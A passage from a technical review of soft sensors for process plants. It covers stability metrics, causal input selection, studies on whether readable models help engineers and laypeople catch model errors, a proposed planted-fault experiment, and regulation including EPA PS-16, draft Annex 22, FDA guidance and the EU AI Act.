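Retraining hardly helped. For one of the networks, a GRU, the error after hidden changes was 22.96 with no adaptation, 22.57 after retraining the last layer and 22.90 after retraining everything. Zong and colleagues' method reduced the error to 18.33. It leaves the network unchanged, and therefore still unreadable, but adds a readable correction with five named parts, such as a fixed offset, a scaling error and a hidden change in load. A language model first estimates the correction from maintenance logs, then process diagnostics and delayed measurements of the target are used to update it.

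The language model contributed little, since the error was 18.47 without its guess. Safety limits that shrink uncertain corrections had a much larger effect. Without them, the error after hidden changes fell to 5.31, while the error after changes visible in the inputs rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Zong and colleagues prefer the version with limits because they consider it better balanced. On these figures, the limits added much more error than they removed, although they might prevent a bad correction in an untested situation.

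### Measuring stability

The 2025 review by Cao and colleagues proposes two numbers for how well a soft sensor copes with different operating conditions. If RMSEᵢ is the error under condition i and E is the number of conditions, they are the average error AE and its standard deviation SE:

- AE = (1/E) Σ RMSEᵢ
- SE = √[Σ(RMSEᵢ − AE)² / (E − 1)]

Suppose a sensor has errors of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55 points with four feedstocks. Its AE is 0.25 and its SE is 0.20. Another sensor with an error of 0.40 on every feedstock has an SE of zero and so looks perfectly stable, but its error is larger on three of the four. A plant therefore needs both numbers and the largest single error. Both formulas count every condition equally, even one that occurs two days a year.

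Cao and colleagues then connect SE to uniform stability, a concept from learning theory. A training method is uniformly β-stable if replacing any one training sample changes the loss (the penalty for an error) by at most β for every possible input. They conclude that SE ≤ β. This doesn't follow. A soft sensor that ignores its training data and always predicts 2.0% impurity has a β of zero, because replacing a sample changes nothing. But if the impurity is 2.0% with one feedstock and 3.0% with another, the sensor's errors are 0 and 1, and SE is 0.71.

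β does not bound SE, because β compares two models, trained on nearly identical data, on the same input, whereas SE compares one model's errors under different conditions. The average of 1,000 laboratory values between 1% and 3% moves by at most 0.002 percentage points when one value changes, but this does not limit how different next year's feedstock will be. Bounding SE requires an assumption about how much the conditions can differ. AE and SE are still useful without β, because a plant can measure them directly, for example by training on all feedstocks except one and testing on the one left out.

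The review also argues that simple, readable models may struggle when conditions change, while ensembles and deep networks can stay stable. It gives no measurements to support this, and some results suggest the opposite. At the Slovnaft refinery, a sensor with one input performed better on later data than five of the six others, although all seven were linear.

### Choosing inputs by cause

Causal variable selection tries to keep only inputs that affect the target, on the grounds that causal relationships still hold when correlations change. It wouldn't have fixed the column equation. Reflux affects impurity, so a causal method should select it, but regression would still give it a coefficient of +0.025 because the unmeasured disturbance affects both reflux and impurity. A strict causal rule would also discard the column's most useful input, the tray thermometer, because its reading is a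 symptom of the impurity and not a cause.

Finding causes is hard. Cao and colleagues note that randomised experiments are seldom practical in large plants, and that simulators need detailed physical knowledge. Methods that use existing records are cheaper, but hidden common causes, such as D in the column, can make their results wrong.

Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, use a method called cross mapping. If reflux affects the butane content of a product, the history of the butane should contain traces of the reflux. For the shared debutaniser data, the method works like this:

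- Take four successive butane values and find the five most similar sequences elsewhere in the record.
- Average the reflux readings a fixed delay before those five moments, giving closer matches more weight.
- Repeat this for every moment, and correlate the averages with the actual reflux readings.

A high correlation counts as evidence that reflux affects butane after that delay. Chen and colleagues try every delay up to 100 time steps, and treat a peak at a negative delay as a sign that the target affects the input instead. A stricter version removes effects that pass through other inputs. The selected readings then go into a PLS model.

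They tested the method on the last 598 of 2,194 debutaniser samples and the last 800 of 2,400 samples from a stirred-tank reactor. None of the models received past values of the target. To see how steady the results were, they moved the boundary between training and validation data to 101 positions for the debutaniser and 21 for the reactor. The table gives the RMSE with the target scaled from 0 to 1.

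| Input selection | Debutaniser, average | Debutaniser, worst | Reactor, average | Reactor, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs and delays | 0.1215 | 0.1232 | 0.1406 | 0.1451 |
| Correlation | 0.1056 | 0.1173 | 0.0951 | 0.0998 |
| Random forest | 0.1144 | 0.1149 | 0.1287 | 0.1309 |
| Cross mapping, all effects | 0.0987 | 0.1097 | 0.0767 | 0.0908 |
| Cross mapping, direct effects | 0.1025 | 0.1032 | 0.0789 | 0.0822 |

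Selecting inputs by cross mapping clearly improved on using all of them, and keeping only those with direct effects gave the best worst-case result. On the debutaniser, both versions also beat an LSTM (0.147), a GRU (0.164) and a transformer (0.162), so in this case a linear model predicted later data better than the deep networks did.

But moving the boundary tests sensitivity to the choice of training data, which is closer to β than to SE. The test samples stayed the same, and Chen and colleagues say that both processes were fairly steady. They leave processes whose causes or delays change over time for future work, though a plant most needs a stable sensor in those cases.

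The plant holds the debutaniser's pressure nearly constant, so the method also missed this variable, although it should matter. If the plant later changes the pressure, the model may be wrong for a reason that nobody could have found in its training data. The method even kept some readings of two bottom temperatures that Chen and colleagues describe as effects of the butane content. In the reactor, by contrast, forcing the model to include recent readings of three variables that the target affects raised the error from 0.077 to 0.112. Whether including such effects helps or hurts seems to depend on the process.

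Cross mapping has two practical limits that are more serious for a readable soft sensor. It needs a regular series of target values during development, and one laboratory sample per shift would probably be too sparse to follow a process that changes within minutes. In a typical run, it also selected 105 debutaniser readings in one version and 358 in the other, far too many coefficients to check against physics.

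Causal methods have also been tested on refinery data. In *A Novel Automated Soft Sensor Design Tool for Industrial Applications*, Cao, Su and colleagues estimated the yield of light oil from the catalytic cracker at the Parkland refinery. They trained on data from January 2023 to mid-March 2024 and tested on the following two and a half months. Their causal method had an RMSE of 1.074 ± 0.013, compared with 1.075 ± 0.032 for a random forest and 1.169 ± 0.036 for PLS. On average, it was about as accurate as the forest. Its smaller spread is more interesting, because the spread appears to come from repeating the test over different periods and is therefore roughly analogous to SE.

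Causality probably does not explain this result. The method builds a weighted sum of current and past readings and chooses the weights that maximise the sum's correlation with the yield. This calculation does not distinguish a cause from a coincidence or a controller's response. The result is still encouraging for readable models, since a linear formula matched a random forest on later data. But on the column's historical records, where reflux and impurity have a correlation of 1, the same calculation would return y = 2 + 0.025R.

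## Do readable models help people catch errors?

Much of the case for readable models is that an engineer could notice errors in them, such as the wrong sign in y = 2 + 0.025R. Few experiments on whether people do notice such errors have involved process engineers. In the largest series of experiments, with members of the public, people who could see a model's coefficients were often worse at spotting its mistakes than people who couldn't.

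### Four abilities and how to test them

A claim that people understand a model can refer to any of four abilities:

- Predicting what the model will output. The experimenter shows someone the inputs and asks for the estimate. For the column equation with T = 4 and R = 2, the right answer is 3.0%. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) adds "what if" questions, in which one input of a familiar case changes.
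- Spotting a wrong prediction. The person sees the inputs and the model's estimate, some of the estimates are wrong, and the experimenter counts how often the person overrules them.
- Finding a fault in the model. The person has to say what is wrong with it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) set 70 laypeople a similar task, which was to work out what in its surroundings had made a software agent fail.
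- Knowing when to rely on the model. The person decides once before seeing the model's advice and once after. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this method to measure how often people switch to correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice.

Someone can be able to predict a model's output, notice its errors or judge when to rely on it without being able to do the other two. Anyone who can multiply can predict the output of 2 + 0.025R without noticing that the plus sign is wrong. Someone who rejects every estimate will catch all the wrong ones, but doesn't know when to rely on the model.

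Questionnaires don't measure any of the four. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations written by a language model, mainly measures perceived understanding and perceived trust. People can feel that they understand a model when they don't.

### Pricing flats with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The task was to price flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model:

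price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Each participant had either this two-input version or one with eight inputs, and saw either the formula or only its output. The two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the flats, so nearly any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 flats and then priced 12 more. A fifth of them had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction m, and gave their own estimate u. The last two flats each had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced them because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. It priced the two-bathroom flat, which had sold for $649,000, at $1.19 million.

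People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, and people who saw the eight-input formula guessed them worst. On the ten ordinary flats, people's own estimates differed from the model's predictions by about the same average amount whether they saw the two-input formula or the eight-input black box. On average, their estimates were less accurate than the model's.

People who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than people with a black box did. People with no model came closest to the real price of the two-bathroom flat.

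The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced all 12 flats before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the team to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The two-input formula and the eight-input black box again influenced people about equally. But this time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each flat themselves.

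The last experiment, with 800 people, tested whether the formula distracts people from odd cases. Half the participants saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One such flat had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million. Without the warning, people shown the formula corrected the model less than people shown a black box, as before. The warning improved estimates and largely removed the difference between the two groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload, which fits these results, though they didn't measure what people looked at.

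### Would engineers do better?

There are good reasons to expect engineers to catch more errors in a readable model than the participants in these experiments did. Participants had three to ten examples to learn from, depending on the experiment, and received a flat payment of $1.00 to $2.50. An engineer may have run the same column for years and has to keep using the soft sensor afterwards. The experimenters also asked for prices, not for criticism of the formula. The formula's weakness was subtle, because both coefficients have the right sign and the formula fails only for unusual combinations of inputs. A reversed sign would be visible in the equation whatever the inputs are.

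But the participants knew enough to spot the problem. Anyone can see that three bathrooms is a lot for one bedroom, yet many participants still accepted the price. An engineer in a control room has far more numbers to look at, and may also miss an unusual one.

Knowledge can also lead to false alarms. The eight-input model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms because that input overlapped with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some people took this for an error. For the same reason, an engineer could wrongly reject a soft sensor that uses several overlapping tray temperatures.

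Equations from symbolic regression can also be much harder to read than the formula for flats. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, put multiple-choice questions about random formulas to 334 students, academics and internet users. Half the questions asked for the output. The rest asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it can become negative, which is also worth asking about an impurity estimate. The team multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence to get a percentage, and fitted this:

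score = 79.1 − 0.2n − 0.5p − 3.4q − 4.5c

Here n is the number of nodes, p is the number of operations, and q is the number of those operations that go beyond plain arithmetic, such as sines and roots. The last variable, c, is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations sits directly inside another. The survey left out exp, but if it is counted like a sine, the nine-node column equation scores 75 and the 21-node alternative scores 63. On the same basis, sin(exp(√(log x))) has only five nodes but scores 49. Length is therefore a poor guide to readability, and a search for soft sensors would do better to penalise nesting.

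The score is rough, with an average error of 26%. It measures whether people can work out what an equation does, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding faults. People were not asked whether a formula was wrong.

### Experts with heatmaps and Shapley values

Explanations helped in one factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 Siemens workers each inspect 200 images of electronic products. All the workers saw a quality score from a neural network, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. The team repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays.

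| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and defective items. The workers took about five seconds per image either way. The radiologists with heatmaps followed the network more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They performed better overall but caught fewer of the network's errors.

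A heatmap on a photograph is also unusually easy to check, because the worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. If a soft sensor's explanation highlights the tray temperature, the engineer still can't see the impurity and may have to wait hours for the laboratory result.

Fraud analysts are in a more similar position, since they judge rows of numbers and can't see the right answer on the screen. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a risk score with either one of eight kinds of Shapley value or no explanation. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy or sped up decisions on difficult cases, but several made people more confident. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy.

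The version that accounts for correlations between inputs increased confidence the most, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. In the two-thermometer example, that version made even 1.3T1 − 1.0T2 look sensible. An engineer who relied on it might approve such a sensor and be more confident in it after checking.

### Operators in mines and pulp mills

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no studies that tested whether operators or engineers catch a soft sensor's errors when given explanations. There was no separate search for experiments with planted bugs, so some may exist. The closest studies come from EXPLAIN, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025. According to ITEA, the research programme behind it, the project began with almost no examples from the process industries to build on.

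For *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (2024), Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues visited 14 Swedish control room operators. Eight worked in copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore, and six in pulp making. A transformer forecast copper recovery for the first group and the kappa number, which measures how much lignin remains in the pulp, for the second. A dashboard showed the weight the model gave each sensor and time step. The facilitators covered the forecast with a sheet of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations.

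Only four of the 13 operators with reported results used the explanations. The other nine looked at the sensors they normally watch and predicted what the process would do, not what the model would output. This is a sensible way to run a plant, but it means a good guess doesn't show that an operator understood the model. All eight flotation operators also had trouble finding what they needed because the dashboard left out sensors they normally use.

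Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) report interviews with the same operators in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Operators who knew little about AI tended to read a high weight as a cause, and wondered why past kappa values should matter for forecasting kappa. Some understood the weights but disagreed with how the model weighted the inputs.

The flotation operators didn't understand why the model used the day of the month. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such inputs may be unsuitable for people with little experience of machine learning. But the operators' confusion could equally be a good objection, because the day of the month has no obvious effect on copper ore and the model may have learned a coincidence.

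*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with five pulp mill operators. Along with the sensor weights, the operators saw similar past situations in which the kappa number had stayed in the target range. Four said that seeing both helped them most in understanding the predictions.

Some sensor names in this prototype were accidentally attached to the wrong data. The team found the error too late to fix it, so they told the operators and asked them to treat the system as a mock-up. As a result, nobody learned whether the operators would have noticed the error themselves. All five still rated their understanding of the sensor weights at six out of seven. None of the three studies reports how often operators caught a wrong forecast, how long they took or how heavy their workload was.

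Larger experiments have tested advice instead of explanations. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They worked in four groups with different kinds of support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes the AI support as a box of suggested actions that a participant could accept. This kind of support can improve performance and reduce workload, but operators may lose track of the plant's state as they come to depend on the support. The results can't show whether an equation would help operators question the advice.

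### Before installation or during an upset

The strongest evidence that readable models help reviewers comes from how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues prepared their flat-pricing experiments. To find flats that the model would misprice, they looked at its coefficients and saw that each extra bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price. They write that finding such flats would have been harder with a black box. But the same formula hindered the people who used it to price flats.

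A reviewer has hours to look for weak points, can try extreme inputs and can ask a colleague. But the people in this example built the model themselves, and it is one example, not an experiment. Someone with a black box could also have raised the number of bathrooms from one to three and seen the price jump by $700,000, but the formula made it obvious where to look.

Human reviewers may also miss many errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. The person was most useful for judging whether plots made scientific sense, while the agents often found problems in code and logs. A plant could divide the review of a soft sensor the same way, with software testing thousands of input combinations and an engineer judging the signs and sizes of the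 effects.

During an upset, an operator has only minutes to act and many alarms to deal with. The flat experiments suggest showing a warning that today's inputs are unusual and keeping the equation one click away. It may also help to ask operators for their own estimate before they see the model's, though this takes time. Written explanations are a further risk. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations for an energy grid, assumes that operators will believe a well-written but wrong explanation, but does not test this.

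### An experiment with planted faults

An experiment could settle much of this with a simulated distillation column, where the true impurity is always known. Every participant would get a tool for changing the inputs and watching the estimate. One group would have only the tool, and each of the other three would also see one of the equation, Shapley values or attention weights. The attention group would need a network trained to match the equation's estimates to within the laboratory error, so that model accuracy doesn't differ between groups.

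In the review stage, each participant would judge 12 soft sensors and name any fault. Six would be sound, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The other six would contain one of two faults:

- A reversed sign, as in y = 2 + 0.025R, which fits the historical data.
- A leaked variable. One input is the laboratory result for the current sample, which the database files under the time of sampling although it arrives hours later. It makes the sensor look excellent on past data and is missing in live use.

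In the live stage, participants would run the column with a sensor that looks sound, y = 2 + 0.9T1 − 0.6T2 − 0.1R. At some point T2 would fail, and the estimate would jump from 2.6% to 5.6%. In other runs the impurity really would rise to 5.6%, so ignoring every high estimate would also be wrong. Half the participants would get a warning when the two thermometers disagree. The experimenters would record each person's own estimate before and after seeing the sensor's, the time taken and a workload rating.

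Suppose people catch 40% of the faulty sensors with the tool alone and 60% when they also have the equation. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 94 independent judgements per group. With six faulty sensors per person, and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, that means 24 people per group, or 96 in all. The formaldehyde study recruited almost as many people, but they were mainly students, so experienced engineers and operators would need a group of their own. The live stage, with two instrument failures per person, could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points.

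The comparison between the equation and the tool alone matters most. If people with only the tool find as many reversed signs as people with the equation, a plant can review a black box just as well and may as well install the more accurate model. If the equation helps during review but not in the live stage, engineers should have it when they approve the sensor, and operators need the warning more than the equation.

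## What must be shown before a plant may rely on a model?

A regulator can approve a soft sensor by comparing its estimates with a reference measurement, whatever the model's form, or by examining its inputs, its training data and the reasons for individual estimates. Each method can miss faults that the other finds. The equation y = 2 + 0.025R would pass the comparison if the plant keeps its usual controller, but it has the effect of reflux backwards, and an engineer who read it would see that the plus sign is wrong. An equation with the right inputs and signs would pass the examination even if every estimate was half a point too high, an error that a few laboratory samples would reveal.

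### Emission monitors

A US plant that uses a soft sensor instead of a gas analyser to show compliance with a federal emission standard must follow EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). The specification is binding law and remains in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code.

The amount of testing depends on how the plant uses the estimates. To report only when emissions exceed a limit, it needs nine comparisons with the reference method, three at each of three loads. To demonstrate continual compliance, it needs nine at each load, which takes about nine and a half hours of sampling. EPA sets these limits on relative accuracy, the error measure in Dow's turbine audits:

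- above 100 ppm, 10%
- from 10 to 100 ppm, 20%
- below 10 ppm, an average difference of no more than 2 ppm

A model for a turbine that emits 40 ppm can therefore pass with twice the percentage error allowed for a turbine that emits more than 100 ppm. If a plant emits less than half its legal limit, the error is calculated as a percentage of that limit instead of the measured emissions, which makes the test even easier to pass.

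A sensor that demonstrates continual compliance must also pass three statistical tests:

- Bias: if the sensor reads low by more than its scatter can explain, the plant has to multiply later estimates by a correction factor. A sensor that averaged 38.5 ppm when the true figure was 40 would need a factor of about 1.04.
- Variance: at each load, the spread of the estimates must be consistent with the spread of the reference measurements.
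- Correlation: over all three loads together, the estimates and measurements must have a correlation of at least 0.8.

The correlation test is easy to pass if emissions depend strongly on load. Suppose they average 30, 40 and 50 ppm at the three loads, with a standard deviation of 3 ppm at each. A sensor that used only the load and predicted those three averages would have a correlation of about 0.94 and a relative accuracy of 8% or better. EPA normally requires at least three inputs, which makes such a sensor less likely but also affects very short equations. The illustrative turbine formula, 10 + 3P/S, has two inputs, so a plant would need special permission to use it, however accurate it was.

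Before the test, the plant must support the permitted range of each input with data or engineering calculations. Otherwise it may use the sensor only within the range of conditions that occurred during the test. Limits on individual inputs can't detect readings that are each within range but can't all be right, such as two thermometers on one tray reading 2 degrees above normal and 3 below. The compulsory daily instrument check might detect them, because comparing duplicate instruments is one of the accepted methods. A plant needs approval before it replaces a failed instrument's reading with a calculated value.

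EPA doesn't require a readable model. If the plant built its sensor on physical principles, it has to state the assumptions. If it used linear or nonlinear regression, it has to make the training data available, preferably as graphs. The plant must also document the design for inspectors. A neural network can meet these conditions as well as Dow's equations did.

After certification, the plant normally compares the sensor with a portable analyser or the reference method three times a quarter, for half an hour each time, and does a nine-run test once a year. The annual test covers only the normal load, so an error that develops at low load could go unnoticed. If the sensor fails a test, or the process changes enough to alter emissions significantly, the plant must recertify it within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever is sooner. This approach suits emissions because testers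 can measure the gas in the stack whenever they need to. It would suit the viscosity sensor less well, since each batch supplied only one laboratory value.

The European counterpart is *Stationary source emissions* (2018), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN. It covers certification of the software and the performance and quality assurance of the monitoring system, whereas US certification takes place after installation. Its stated scope does not include a requirement for a readable model. CEN closed a review enquiry on it in September 2025, and it remains valid. Unlike the US rule, it isn't binding by itself, so a plant must follow it only if a law, permit or contract refers to it.

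### The EU's draft Annex 22 for medicines

Annex 22 would add a section on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as a work in progress. Annex 22 therefore imposes no duties yet, but manufacturers must already follow GMP, including its existing annex on computerised systems.

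PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that learned their function from data and that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would cover a soft sensor that helps decide whether a tablet blend is acceptable, but not one that only estimates steam use. Readable models aren't exempt. A formula from symbolic regression gets its form and constants from data, so the annex would cover it even after an engineer had typed it into the control system. The annex would not cover an equation with constants from a textbook.

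For these critical uses, the draft admits only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Applied to different soft sensors, this means:

- PLS models, equations and neural networks qualify if their constants are fixed.
- An attention model also qualifies. It calculates new weights for each sample, but identical readings produce identical weights.
- The viscosity network that estimates its own noise should qualify, because it gives the same mean and standard deviation each time. A Bayesian network that draws new random weights for every estimate would not.
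- An ensemble that automatically adjusts its models' weights after each laboratory result does not qualify, because it keeps learning during use.
- The sensor that prompted GPT-4o does not qualify, because the draft rules out large language models by name.

A plant could still refit an equation every quarter, but it would have to document each change, decide whether the model needed a new test, and justify any decision not to run one.

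The test data must cover the full range of intended use, including rare conditions, and each subgroup must be large enough for a reliable result. A plant that takes three laboratory samples a day would need 67 days to collect 50 samples for each of four feedstocks, and the RMSE measured for each feedstock would still be uncertain by about 10%.

PIC/S also wants developers to have no access to the test data, and wants a record of how often the data have been used. An inspector could then see from the record if a team had tried 20 sensors on the same samples and reported only the best result, which may be due to luck. But the draft allows a plant to split the test data from a larger pool before training, and doesn't mention the leakage that a random split causes. The draft also allows the plant to collect the test data after training, which avoids most of that problem.

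The model must perform at least as well as whatever it replaces. If a soft sensor replaces a laboratory test with a standard error of 0.10 points, its error against the true value should be no larger. A sensor exactly as accurate as the test would have an RMSE of about 0.14 against laboratory results, which contain their own error, so a plant that required 0.10 would reject it. If the sensor only fills the gaps between laboratory samples, it should be compared with the previous laboratory value, which may be up to eight hours old.

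### Recorded features and human review

During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision, using Shapley values, LIME or heatmaps where applicable. Before the plant approves the results, someone checks whether those features are appropriate. This check examines how the model works, but the model doesn't have to be readable.

The review could easily miss a serious fault. For y = 2 + 0.025R, a record that lists reflux as the main feature would look sensible because reflux does affect purity, but the reviewer also needs to see the sign. The draft also does not specify how to treat correlated inputs. This matters because Shapley values that respect correlations can make even the sensor with 1.3T1 − 1.0T2 look reasonable. An equation would let the reviewer check both points directly.

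A plant may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to train and monitor that person and may need to have every output reviewed. Reviewing every output is hardly practical for a soft sensor that gives an estimate every minute, or 1,440 a day.

Checking outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile production site, and at a packaging site it never rated an incident above medium. Reviewers approved each rating because it looked plausible. Bhandari's team found the error only when it compared several months of results by site. Checking single predictions could likewise miss the error in a soft sensor that always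 reads slightly low with one feedstock.

The exclusion of adaptive models may be lifted. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 where the agency asked experts how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what safeguards they would need. For soft sensors, whether Annex 22 allows adaptive models matters more than whether it allows language models, because automatic updating is a common remedy for drift.

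### Drug manufacturing in the United States

US drug makers must follow current good manufacturing practice whatever software they use, as an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stressed in RAPS's *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI*. FDA's guidance on AI, by contrast, is advice. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes the seven-step procedure that FDA proposed in draft guidance in January 2025. The manufacturer:

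1. defines the question that the model will help answer
2. defines the model's role
3. assesses the risk
4. plans how to show that the model is credible
5. carries out the plan
6. documents the results and any deviations
7. decides whether the model is adequate for that role

FDA slides apply this procedure to a neural network for a continuous production line. The question is whether the concentration of the active ingredient in the final blend is within specification. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. If the plant also tests the finished tablets, it needs less evidence for the model than if it released them on the model's estimate alone.

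These steps don't limit manufacturers to one type of model, whereas the draft Annex 22 excludes whole classes of models from critical use. A readable equation could make the evidence easier to gather, but the manufacturer would still have to test the equation's estimates. *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI* says that FDA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring a model after approval.

More specific advice may follow. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in July that FDA planned a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, says that two FDA employees sit on the Annex 22 drafting group, so the US and EU approaches may also converge.

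### When a soft sensor is a safety component

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but most of its demands on industrial models apply only to high-risk systems. In the text adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A soft sensor that is a safety component can be high-risk in two ways:

- It helps run critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.
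- It is part of a product under EU safety law, such as pressure equipment, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. These duties apply from 2 August 2028.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists both dates. They come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. Before the amendment, the date for infrastructure was 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment also clarifies the Act's scope, so a plant should classify its model under the amended text.

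A purity sensor at a refinery would normally fall outside both groups, because a wrong estimate usually spoils the product without endangering anyone. A model that estimates the pressure in a public gas main and closes a valve when it gets too high would probably fall in the first group. A sensor that helps set the fuel flow to a power-station boiler is harder to classify. If an independent device shuts the boiler down when it overheats, that device performs the safety function, but the plant would still have to show that the device works when the soft sensor is wrong.

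The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and suitable accuracy. Users must also be able to interpret the output, but the Act doesn't require the model itself to be readable, so a supplier might comply with a black box that comes with explanations and clear instructions. A short equation might fall outside the Act, because it is debatable whether a fixed formula meets the definition of an AI system, which must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs.

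### Advice on AI in control systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. Operational technology means the computers and instruments that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend that operators understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and continuing tests, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. CISA warns, for example, that a process model can drift over time and that AI can lead a plant to bypass a safety process.

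The column's soft sensor could fail safely if a rule took it out of the control loop when the two thermometers' readings differed by more than a degree. The controller would then hold the reflux steady until an operator took over. When T2 read 5 degrees too low, this rule would have stopped the controller from acting on the false estimate of 5.6% impurity, whether the estimate came from an equation or a neural network.
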